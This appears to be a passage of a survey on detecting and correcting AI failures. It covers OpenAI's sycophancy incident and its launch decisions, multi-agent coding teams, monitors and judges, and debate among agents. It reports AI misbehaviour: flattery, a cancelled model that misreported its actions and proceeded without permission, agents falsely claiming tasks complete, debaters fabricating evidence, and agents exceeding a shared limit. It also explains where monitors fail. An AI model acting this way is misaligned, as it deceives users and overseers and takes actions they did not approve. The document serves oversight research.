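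The thumbs signal may not have been the whole cause. OpenAI replaced the April update with a version from late March that was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. A signal first added in April cannot explain the behaviour of a model released in March, though OpenAI's first statement suggests that earlier versions may also have learned from thumbs ratings in some way. Georgetown Law also quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update's original system prompt had unintended effects on the model's behaviour.

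Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that sycophancy can start earlier in training. They used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

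This does not rule out the thumbs signal as a cause. The open models learned from prepared sets of preferences, and ratings from a chatbot's own users may reward flattery more strongly. But Yang and colleagues' results suggest that removing the thumbs signal would leave some sycophancy. On that view, the primary signal was restraining a tendency the model already had, which fits OpenAI's explanation that the update weakened a restraint.

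### Promises about future launches

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give expert testers' judgements more weight and let volunteers try some updates first. It also said it would formally treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, hallucination and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good.

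In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also asked who had approved the April launch and what results the model had needed to pass.

OpenAI did later add the sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with GPT-5 that August, describes how the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the model that replaced it. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Using the score in training directly reduces the total reward for flattery but, like penalizing disagreement within an ensemble, also makes the score less reliable as a warning.

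OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* records that by October 2025 the company had also created a test set for emotional reliance on the chatbot. That month, however, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company still cared a great deal about the metrics on which the April update had done well.

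### Two later conflicts

In August 2026, OpenAI again had to choose between tests that disagreed. Before updating ChatGPT's models, it ran deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the update, reports that 9.9% of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's messages did not comply with its safety policies, three times the previous model's 3.3%. Tests with real users, however, showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the disparity.

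This time the unfavourable result was a number, and OpenAI published it. The decision is still uncomfortably similar to the one in April 2025, because OpenAI again launched a model when live tests looked better than another check. The simulated users were adversarial, so they may have exaggerated the risk to ordinary people. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of ChatGPT's traffic, so a live test can easily miss a change in them. The system card does not state how many such conversations the live test included, so readers cannot tell which result deserves more trust. It also includes no sycophancy score, though OpenAI may have measured one without publishing it.

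A month later, in late September, OpenAI made the opposite choice and cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. It had already introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the new model was better at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued with a task without asking the user for permission.

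The cancellation shows that OpenAI will now block a more capable model because of how it behaves. It is weaker evidence that the company would act on testers' impressions alone, because GPT-6.1 Astra had also done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI has not publicly described stopping a launch on impressions alone while the metrics looked good. It may have done so quietly, since a company has little reason to announce that it delayed a minor update.

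## Agent teams with divided roles: planners, coders, testers and reviewers

At OpenAI, people weighed the conflicting evidence and decided whether to launch, but in a team of AI agents, a language model often makes such decisions. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools, for example to run code. In a typical team of agents that writes software, a planner divides the task into steps, a coder writes the program, a tester writes and runs tests, and a reviewer approves the result or sends it back. Each agent works mainly from what the previous one passed on, so a fact that one agent leaves out may never reach the rest.

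Suppose an airline wants a program to decide bereavement claims, which customers must make within 90 days of buying the ticket. The planner writes "accept claims made within 90 days" and leaves out the starting date. The coder counts from the date of the flight. The tester reads the code, tries one claim made a week after a flight and another a year after, and gets the expected results. The reviewer sees that the tests pass and approves the program. But if a customer buys a ticket on 1 March, flies on 20 April and claims on 15 June, the claim comes 106 days after the purchase but 56 days after the flight, so the program pays a claim it should refuse.

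The planner and the coder had contradictory readings of the rule, but the plan left out the planner's reading, so nobody could compare the two. The tester then checked the program against the coder's reading instead of the airline's. A tester working from the airline's original request, without seeing the code, would have been more likely to find the mistake.

### A taxonomy of failed teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a list of 14 failure modes that many later studies use. The modes fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. The researchers collected 1,642 traces, which record what the agents wrote and did, from seven frameworks (software packages for building agent teams). Human annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement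 expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model did much of the later labelling.

Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32% of the failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites 36.94%, which comes from an earlier version of the study with only slightly more than 200 traces.

Even the lower figure overstates how often information gets lost between agents. A mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own action is the largest failure mode in the group, at about 13% of all failures, and it can also happen to an agent working alone. Withholding information accounts for less than 1%, and ignoring another agent's input for about 2%. However, annotators can label only what appears in a trace, so they would miss an assumption the planner never wrote down. They would probably have put the refund program under a different mode, such as failing to ask for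 clarification (about 7%).

The agents that should catch these mistakes often miss them. Cemri and colleagues found that verifiers tend to check only superficial things, such as whether the code compiles. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents running on newer models. Approving faulty output was the failure mode whose frequency differed most between failed and successful runs. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Some of this gap is to be expected, because a failed run contains more faulty output to approve.

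### Disagreements that agents notice and ignore

Two studies from October 2026 examined agents that do have conflicting information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work for different people or companies and keep their files private. It identified 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs. Some agents repeated a calculation, but the researchers found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source.

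Agents sometimes noticed a contradiction but failed to act on it. One shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim to be out of stock for 18 days conflicted with a warehouse list showing available units, but it still abandoned the purchase. In a software release, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK" but had no power to enforce the warning, and the release agent shipped the package.

In these cases an agent had measured the disagreement, but the system did not require anyone to act on it. Checks worked when the developers had built them into the process, such as a program that compared two sets of results and rejected them if they differed. Shekkizhar and colleagues used AI agents to tag most of the runs, and they claim only that these failures occur, without estimating how often.

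*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. In each debate, several agents answered the same question, read each other's answers and revised their own. At least one error also appeared in 91% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Failures to correct an error appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones, and premature agreement appeared in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Agents holding the correct answer often gave it up when they were in the minority.

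Assigning explicit roles to the debaters had no detectable effect on how often they failed. Giving them a retriever cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. This is only indirect evidence about software teams. Debaters all answer the same question, so their answers are easy to compare, but a planner and a coder produce different kinds of output.

### Patches that pass their tests and stay vulnerable

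Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, traced security flaws through teams of coding agents. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven frameworks, four that divide the work among several agents and three that use a single agent. All seven ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In 85 of the tasks, the agents had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in the other 65, repair a known vulnerability in an open-source project. Of the 1,050 runs, 1,030 produced a valid result.

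The researchers put each patch through four checks:

1. The code has no syntax errors.
2. It passes the available functional tests.
3. Bandit, a program that scans Python code for insecure patterns, finds no severe problem.
4. A score for how easily an attacker could exploit the code stays below 15.

The score in the fourth check adds points for risky features and subtracts up to 10 for safeguards. For example, running a system command adds 10 points. This is multiplied by 1.5 if the patch takes input from outside, and by 1.3 if running commands is the weakness the agents were supposed to fix. With both increases, the score is 10 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 19.5, enough to flag the patch unless it has safeguards.

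Of the patches that passed the first two checks, 252 failed at least one of the others. Bai and colleagues read these and confirmed 170 as silent failures, so about a third of the flags were false alarms. They rated 22 of the 170 as critical. In 82 of the 170 (48%), the agents omitted a necessary defence, often by editing the code around a dangerous command and leaving the command in place. In 52 (31%), they introduced a new vulnerability, such as a secret key written into the code. In the other 36 (21%), they added a defence that an attacker could get around.

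One task involved a program that opened files named by the user. Without a safeguard, a user could enter something like "../../passwords" to read a private file outside the permitted folder, an attack called path traversal. The planner divided the work into reading the file and formatting the response, but did not mention restricting access to that folder. The coder followed the plan. The reviewer checked that the program had all the requested features and approved it.

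A defence against this attack can also look sound but fail. In another run, an agent compared the file's path with the permitted folder's path as plain text. This check could accept a file in "/files/public-old" because its path starts with "/files/public".

### Where the flaws began

The multi-agent frameworks produced 115 of the 170 confirmed failures. For each of those failures, Bai and colleagues identified the first role whose output showed the flaw.

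| How the flaw arose | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| The plan left out a security requirement | 31 |
| The design left out or weakened a defence | 29 |
| The design introduced a new vulnerability | 27 |
| The coder made the mistake and there was no reviewer | 20 |
| Other mistakes in the code | 6 |
| Patterns involving a quality-assurance role | 2 |

In 87 of the 115 cases (76%), the flaw first appeared in the plan or the design, before any agent had written the program, and later agents built on it. All 27 new vulnerabilities from the design stage came from two frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, which generate extra material such as configuration files. The functional tests may never use these files, and usually no agent is assigned to check all of them for security.

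The planners' share of the blame is probably smaller than 76%. A plan cannot list every precaution, and a competent programmer would keep users inside the permitted folder without being told. The figure is better evidence that someone could have caught most of these flaws earlier.

The reviewers rarely flagged the flaws in these cases, but the study doesn't measure how often reviewers catch flaws, because Bai and colleagues counted only vulnerabilities that reached the final patch. That count excludes any that a reviewer caught and the team fixed.

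In the study, about 19% of the runs that divided the work among several agents ended in a silent failure, compared with about 12% of the single-agent runs. However, the researchers did not choose the tasks to be representative, and a team whose patches pass more functional tests also has more chances to fail silently. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

### Three agents in agreement, and a scanner that disagreed

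In the path traversal case, the conflict was between the reviewer's approval of a security repair and the evidence that the repair was insecure. The planner, coder and reviewer shared an error, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed it. The functional tests were consistent with the security scan, since a program can work correctly and still be unsafe.

That conflict was easy to measure because Bandit is a free tool and the researchers ran it on every patch. But they ran it after the agents had finished, so the agents could not act on the results. A team could run the scan before the reviewer decides and require the reviewer to resolve each severe warning. A false alarm rate of about one in three would be tolerable, since a false alarm only requires another look at the code. The scan would still miss flaws that match no known pattern.

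A second team of agents would have been a less reliable check, because on 26 tasks at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness in the code. These cases made up 107 of the 170 failures. All the frameworks used the same model and similar prompts, so the study cannot show whether the shared weaknesses came from the model or from the difficulty of the tasks.

Another approach is to check the work at every handoff. *Maat* (2026) describes software that uses fixed rules to compare each agent's output with the original requirements and to check that names and other details stay consistent from one agent to the next. These checks could have caught the missing starting date in the refund program. They would have caught the path traversal flaw only if someone had listed the safe folder as a requirement. So far, the match between these checks and Cemri and colleagues' failure modes is conceptual,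 with no measurements of how many failures the checks prevent.

### When every agent is right and the team is wrong

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) sets out mathematical conditions for two kinds of team failure. The first occurs when an agent lacks a fact it needs. An agent can always choose a valid action if and only if every set of situations it can't tell apart has at least one valid action in common. In the refund example, the coder has the same plan whether the 90 days start at the purchase or at the flight, but no single program is right in both situations. The coder can't work out which start date applies by reasoning further, but it can ask the planner.

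If k situations look the same and each needs a different action, no strategy can guarantee a chance of success above 1/k. Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which three different histories of a project produced the same log. A language model solved all 40 when it could see the event that determined the right action. With that event hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, close to the 13 expected from guessing, even when it reasoned for longer, took votes or divided the work into roles.

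The second kind of failure can happen even when the agents have all the necessary information between them. It resembles the contradiction among three fare pages, any two of which were consistent. Suppose three agents in the travel assistant arrange a flight, a hotel and a museum visit, and each can choose Friday or Saturday. They have three rules to follow:

- The flight and the hotel check-in must be on the same day, because the customer will not pay for an unused night.
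- The hotel check-in and the museum visit must be on the same day, because the hotel's free museum tickets are valid only then.
- The flight and the museum visit must be on different days, because the flight lands after the museum closes.

Each pair of agents can confirm that suitable days exist. But the first two rules together put the flight and the museum visit on the same day, which the third rule forbids. Once each agent has committed to a day, at least one check must fail. Heng notes that agents usually exchange plans and constraints, which are only possibilities, instead of comparing commitments.

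Pairwise checks are enough if lines drawn between every two agents whose work has to match form no loop. Agreement between each pair then guarantees that the whole can fit together, a result that Heng takes from database theory. A chain from planner to coder to tester has no loop, and neither does a team in which every agent deals only with a coordinator that holds all the shared information. The three travel agents form a triangle, and a reviewer that sends work back to the planner also closes a loop. A loop removes the guarantee, though it does not by itself make the team inconsistent. Checking agents in threes or fours does not restore the guarantee in general, because for any fixed group size, a larger loop can contain a contradiction that checks of that size miss.

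Heng found such contradictions in practice when agents merged lists of concepts. For example, one agent might match "carriage" with "coach" and another "coach" with "bus", although the first list treats carriages and buses as different things. The agents left a hidden conflict in 9 of 40 merges. A pairwise check never flagged a conflict, but a check of the whole network let the system remove all nine.

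Some rules apply to the team as a whole. In another test, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands. Each command was justified on its own, but the team exceeded the limit in all five runs. Showing the agents a running total helped in only one run out of five. When the software around the agents blocked the twenty-first command, no run exceeded the limit. Five runs per version is a small sample, but the last result follows from the design.

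### Detecting failure from the shape of a run

A monitor can look at features of a run, such as how many steps it took and which tools the agents used, instead of comparing what the agents believe. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research, tested this on 4,275 trajectories, or traces, from a stock market assistant with three agents and 894 from a writing assistant with nine. The figure of 4,275 is probably a misprint for 4,725, because the paper lists 1,804 normal runs and 2,921 anomalous ones, and its test results fit the larger total.

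They summarized each run using 16 features, including its length, duration and number of tool calls. Their best detector, which learned from labelled examples, was 98% accurate on the stock market runs and 95% accurate on the writing runs. Another detector, which learned only from normal runs and flagged anything unusual, was 96% and 90% accurate. Labelling every run anomalous would have been about 62% and 64% accurate.

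These results are less impressive given how the runs were labelled. Pathak and colleagues called a run anomalous if it left the expected path, used any agent or tool more than once, or logged an error. A detector can largely reconstruct those labels by counting steps and tool calls, and such counts were among its most important features. A question about two companies' share prices might need the price tool twice, and the run would then be labelled anomalous even if the answer was right. The researchers list missing details in an answer as a type of silent failure, but they did not label runs for it, so a run could count as normal even if it left out half the answer.

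In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) judged runs by their results. Their agents served simulated airline and retail customers, and a run succeeded only if it left the company's database in the correct state. Of 660 runs, 596 failed. Only 66 of the failures had an identifiable step that made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, for example by politely handing the customer to a human.

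Such an omission barely changes the pattern of steps and errors in a run, because the agent can make it without repeating a step or triggering an error. The table shows how well different signals separated failed runs from successful ones.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Language model asked whether the run failed | 0.433 |
| Similarity to the text of successful runs | 0.551 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
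| Detector for repeated steps | 0.670 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| The agent's internal activations | 0.787 |

Counting steps worked fairly well for the airline (0.769), where failing agents ran for longer, but poorly for the retailer (0.585). A threshold that suits one task may therefore be useless for another.

The best signal came from inside the model. At each step, Naagarajan and Streif took the list of d numbers that the model had computed just before acting, h, and measured how unusual it was:

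z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each number over successful runs. A run's score is its highest z. This requires no examples of failure, but it does require access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give their customers. On failures with no tool errors, the AUROC fell to 0.624. The tests also used single agents running on small open models, so the signal may be weaker or stronger in a team.

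As with the claim checkers, most alarms can be false when failures are rare. If 5% of runs fail, and a monitor flags half of those and 10% of the good runs, about four in five of its alarms are false. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their monitor to choose which runs people should review first.

### Why judges miss false claims of success

Companies often use a language model to read a transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, the judge was a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. It labeled 99% of the runs failures, so its verdicts were almost useless. The probability it gave for each verdict ranked the runs no better than chance.

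A better judge or prompt may not solve the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that told customers a task was complete when it was not. The paper tried five judge models and five prompts on a newer version of the same customer service test, and even gave judges the full specification of the correct result. No combination had an AUROC above 0.65.

The judges could not see the database, which was the evidence they needed. An agent can write "I've cancelled your booking" whether or not the booking still exists, and the transcript may look much the same in both cases. Comparing several judges can reveal something about their error rates, but it does not supply the missing evidence. Agents that reasoned at length did not report their results more accurately. The one with the highest rate of false success, Qwen3-Max-Thinking at 79%, often used its reasoning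 to justify its claim of success instead of checking it.

A much simpler program, trained on labelled examples to classify the wording of the agent's closing message, did better than the judges, with an AUROC of 0.83. It probably relied on phrases that agents tend to use when they claim too much, and such clues may stop working when conditions change. When Naagarajan and Streif changed the model that played the customer, the AUROC of their own text signal fell from 0.805 to 0.547.

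Detectors also did better with labelled examples in *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), where teams of agents solved escape-room puzzles with a known right answer at each step. The best of 25 detectors reached an AUROC of 0.88 after training on labelled errors, while language models without examples reached only 0.54 to 0.60. Planning errors were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. When one error led to others, detectors tended to miss the first more often than those in the middle of the chain. These are serious weaknesses if most flaws begin in the plan, as they did in the code-repair study.

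Checking an agent's result directly appears to work much better than reading the agent's account of it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, agents falsely claimed success about 3% of the time in settings where an independent process could verify their actions, compared with 44% to 52% where it could not. The settings involved different kinds of task, which may explain some of the gap. But if an agent claims to have cancelled a booking, a program that looks up the booking does not need to judge whether the claim is convincing.

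## Parallel agents whose intermediate beliefs are compared

Agents' beliefs are easier to compare when the agents attempt the same problem separately than when they divide the work. *ExComm* (2026), by researchers at KAIST, Amazon and Together AI, describes a system that compares beliefs while the agents are still working. Many other methods wait until each agent has an answer, and by then an early mistake may have affected everything after it.

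### How ExComm finds and settles a conflict

Each agent keeps two documents, a list of beliefs and a plan. The list contains the facts given in the problem and any the agent has since worked out or looked up. The plan is a to-do list of completed and remaining steps. The agent picks a task from the plan, carries it out with tools such as a Python interpreter or a web search, and then updates its beliefs and, if necessary, its plan.

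After each of these rounds, a separate component called the consistency module does the following:

1. It collects the belief lists of all the agents.
2. It extracts conflicts, which are sets of factual claims that cannot all be true.
3. It uses tools to find out which claim in each conflict is correct.
4. It sends the result and a justification only to the agents whose claims conflicted.

Suppose four agents working on a problem need the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8. (The paper uses a version of this example with two agents.) Agent A finds 96. Agents B and C stop searching too early and answer 72. Agent D is busy with another part of the problem.

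| Agent | Belief before the check | What the module sends | Belief list after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 96 is correct | 96, with a note confirming it |
| B | 72 | 96 is correct | 72, with a note that 96 is correct |
| C | 72 | 96 is correct | 72, with a note that 96 is correct |
| D | None | Nothing | Unchanged |

The module runs a short program, which shows that 72 and 96 are both divisible by 6 and 8 and that 96 is larger. A vote would have chosen 72 by two to one. The agents cannot read each other's belief lists, so their work stays largely separate.

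### Why corrections do not overwrite beliefs

The module adds its correction to B's list and leaves the 72 in place. B treats the correction as an outside suggestion that may be wrong, and has a reason to re-examine the point.

The module can make mistakes too. If it overwrote the agents' beliefs with a false claim, they would all hold the same false belief, and the next comparison would find no conflict. On one test question, the module confused two units and "corrected" a valid calculation. The agents still had the original calculation on their lists, recognised the module's mistake and answered correctly.

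A second module keeps the agents' plans different. Agents with identical prompts tend to solve a problem in similar ways, and if they make the same mistake, there is no conflict to find. For example, if A and B both plan to count down from 100, the module can tell B to list the multiples of 6 and pick out those divisible by 8. B has to follow this instruction, although it may reject a correction.

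In one competition problem, the agents' plans converged on coordinate geometry until the module told one agent to try a method without coordinates. Only that agent solved the problem. The case also shows a weakness of ExComm, which chooses its final answer by majority vote, so a lone correct agent can be outvoted.

### How many errors produce a conflict

To find out how many errors a comparison could expose, the researchers ran four agents that did not communicate with each other. All four used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and GAIA, a test of practical questions that may require web searches, files and code.

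Three language models acted as critics. They used a reference solution to identify each agent's factual errors and to check what the other three agents had established by the same step.

| What the other agents had established | AIME | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| At least one had a different claim on the same point | 71.5% | 67.0% |
| All had made the same error | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| None had a relevant belief | 22.9% | 19.4% |

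About 70% of the errors therefore left a conflict that a comparison could detect. This is the most the consistency module could catch by comparing beliefs, since it may miss some conflicts. The labels are uncertain because language models assigned them, and one of the critics was the same model the agents used.

The first row includes cases in which both conflicting claims were wrong. In these cases, the conflict still shows that there is an error, but choosing between the claims cannot fix it. The critics also counted an error as conflicting when three agents made it and the fourth disagreed, so the low figures in the second row don't mean that agents rarely made the same mistake.

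### What ExComm gained, and from which part

The researchers tested ExComm with two small models and averaged the results over two years of AIME and the three levels of GAIA.

| Method | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.1% | 49.2% |
| Four independent agents and a vote | 39.8% | 56.7% |
| Best method without communication | 40.5% | 57.3% |
| ExComm with four agents | 46.2% | 62.3% |

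ExComm beat the best alternative by 5.7 percentage points with Gemini and 5.0 with Qwen. For Gemini, that alternative was a tree search, which explores several lines of reasoning and drops the weaker ones. For Qwen, it was a group of independent agents that periodically revised their own work.

Running more independent agents narrows the gap with ExComm. Eight independent Gemini agents averaged 44.7%, 1.5 points below ExComm with four. ExComm had lower usage fees than the eight agents but took longer, with a median of 10.45 minutes per question against 7.94.

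The researchers also measured error recovery, the share of errors that agents corrected before giving a final answer. With Gemini, ExComm recovered from 38.7% of errors, compared with 19.9% for the best alternative. With Qwen, the difference was much smaller, at 61.8% against 57.7%, although accuracy rose almost as much as it had with Gemini. Better error recovery may therefore explain only part of the accuracy gain with Qwen.

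Another test added ExComm's parts one at a time, using Gemini. The table shows the results for AIME 2024 and for GAIA's hardest level.

| Version | AIME accuracy | AIME recovery | GAIA accuracy | GAIA recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 65.3% | 32.6% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| With corrections that overwrite | 68.3% | 33.5% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| With appended corrections | 71.4% | 33.6% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
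| With diverse plans as well | 72.5% | 50.6% | 14.8% | 25.6% |

On AIME, comparing and correcting beliefs accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy but hardly changed error recovery. On GAIA, it barely affected accuracy, and nearly all the gain came from diverse plans. These findings support comparing beliefs less strongly than the headline results seem to.

But the researchers always added diverse plans last, so the test cannot show how well the plans would have worked alone. Diverse plans may create more conflicts for the consistency module to resolve, in which case the system needs both.

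### Discussion that spreads the error

The ExComm paper also tested multi-agent debate, the format that Pitre and colleagues studied. Debate averaged 41.0% with Gemini, barely better than the 39.8% for independent agents. The debating agents also reasoned more alike than ExComm's agents did.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that one reason is that agents often conform to the group even when it is wrong. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of ten identical agents running on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. Agreement within a team reached 90.1% while accuracy fell below that of simpler methods. In the worst case, the share of problems that at least one agent had solved was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the team answered correctly in the end. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as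 many tokens as letting each agent revise its work alone, and was no more accurate.

Mixing models does not reliably help. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten teams drawn from three models. Debate lowered the accuracy of all ten on common-sense questions, though it helped several of them with school mathematics. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Telling them they would be rewarded only for correct answers did not solve the problem.

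*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports that a single erroneous message from another agent can override an agent's correct answer, even when the agent has enough evidence to answer correctly. This happened to up to 32% of correct answers. In 94% of the cases the researchers audited, the agent switched to the specific wrong answer in the message.

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested three agents and found that describing the relations between them more positively made false agreement more common. The share of initial disagreements that ended in unanimous wrong answers rose from 11.2% to 32.0%.

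However, agents sometimes change their answers without being influenced by other agents. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o. On questions where the copies disagreed, they changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing the other copies' answers. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29% changed to another copy's answer once the model could see the others' choices. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

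Overall, the gains and losses cancelled out. A majority vote was right on 77.35% of all the questions whether the copies had read each other's reasoning or reconsidered alone, but discussion used 57% more tokens.

### Why agreement can rise while accuracy stays the same

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, use a simple mathematical model of how agents update their beliefs during a debate. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every response it has seen with that answer.

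Let A be the agent's total weight and p the correct answer's share of it. Suppose the agent sees N responses, each of which is also correct with probability p on average. These responses add N to the total weight and, on average, pN to the weight of the correct answer. The expected new share is

(pA + pN)/(A + N) = p.

On average, then, discussion leaves the agent's chance of being right unchanged. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. A particular debate can still move towards the right answer or a wrong one, and the agents tend to move together.

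If five agents answer yes/no questions independently and each is right 60% of the time, any two of them disagree on 48% of questions, and a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. If discussion always brings all five to the same answer without favouring the correct one, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the vote's accuracy falls to 60% and the agents no longer disagree.

The only term that has changed in the earlier formula for the disagreement rate is j, the share of questions on which both agents are wrong, which rose from 16% to 40%. Discussion has removed the disagreement that served as a warning, but the agents make as many individual errors as before.

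Real debates seldom reach this extreme, but experiments by Choi and colleagues point to the same conclusion. They gave seven tests to five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A vote on the initial answers averaged about 77%, while the best of nine versions of debate averaged 74% and a single agent 72%. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) likewise found that adding agents generally improved accuracy, whereas longer discussion before a vote slightly reduced it.

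### When discussion helps

The martingale model assumes that agents count answers and cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, studied what happens when they can. They divide the questions into those that an initial vote gets right (a share V), those where the right answer is present but outvoted (H), and those where no agent proposes it (M). The gain from discussion is then

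H × R + M × I − V × L,

where R is the share of outvoted answers that discussion rescues, I the share of missing answers that it finds, and L the share of the vote's correct answers that it spoils.

Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, the right answer is outvoted on 10%, and no agent proposes it on 20%. If discussion recovers 40% of the outvoted answers, finds 5% of the missing ones and overturns 5% of the vote's correct ones, accuracy rises by 4 + 1 − 3.5 = 1.5 percentage points. If it overturns 10% of the correct ones instead, accuracy falls by 2 points. Discussion is riskier for a team that already votes well, because there are few wrong answers left to correct and many right ones that it could overturn.

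Zhao and colleagues found that debate barely helped the older Qwen2.5-3B but persistently helped Qwen3-4B. Across eight sets of questions, four debating copies of the newer model averaged 74.8%, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 separate answers. Most of that gap came from one set of 60 questions about morality, so the average may exaggerate the benefit.

Discussion also helps little when no agent has the right answer. In a controlled test, Hao and colleagues varied how many of an agent's four peers were correct. The agent was right 5.6% of the time with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer helped only slightly, although discussion would be most valuable in that case.

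Discussion rules can make a correct minority more persuasive. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of different models to find mistakes in other models' answers. The models missed different mistakes, and perfectly combining their judgements would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors.

When the researchers told the two models to reach a consensus, the stronger one often gave up correct judgements, and the result was close to the average of the two. When they told the models to compete, the models fabricated evidence and overstated their claims. Only one version did better on average than the stronger model working alone. It asked the models to add missing evidence, accept each other's valid points and support their claims with quotations, which software checked for an exact match with the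 source.

ExComm follows a similar principle, since a program's result settled the conflict between 96 and 72. Checking evidence is harder when a question has no source to quote and no calculation to run, as with many common-sense questions.

Another option is to train a controller to choose which peers each agent consults. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Group Perspective Matters* and reported higher accuracy with fewer tokens.

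### Saving the disagreement before it disappears

An agent that adopts the group's answer may still carry traces of its original answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four models questions such as "What is the capital of the country containing the Sagrada Familia?" Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The models adopted the peers' answer on 8%, 25%, 39% and 90% of questions.

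As the models answered, the researchers decoded their internal activations and looked for the unstated link, in this case Spain. Even after giving in, three of the four models ranked the link among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated control, by 22 to 85 percentage points. The fourth, a Llama model, showed almost no difference.

This does not prove that there was a hidden disagreement between the models. Ni and Zou still found the link after removing the model's earlier answer, so a model may work out "Spain" from the question while repeating "Rome".

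However, one Qwen model gave in on 8% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89% when the researchers hid it. ExComm's appended corrections may have another advantage here, because they leave the agent's original belief on its list.

Saving every agent's answer before the discussion starts is much simpler. In Hao and colleagues' study, the five copies of GPT-4o initially disagreed on 21% of the questions. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that an alarm on every such question would have caught about half of the questions that the initial vote got wrong. It would have missed the other half because all five copies gave the same wrong answer. About four in ten alarms would have been false.

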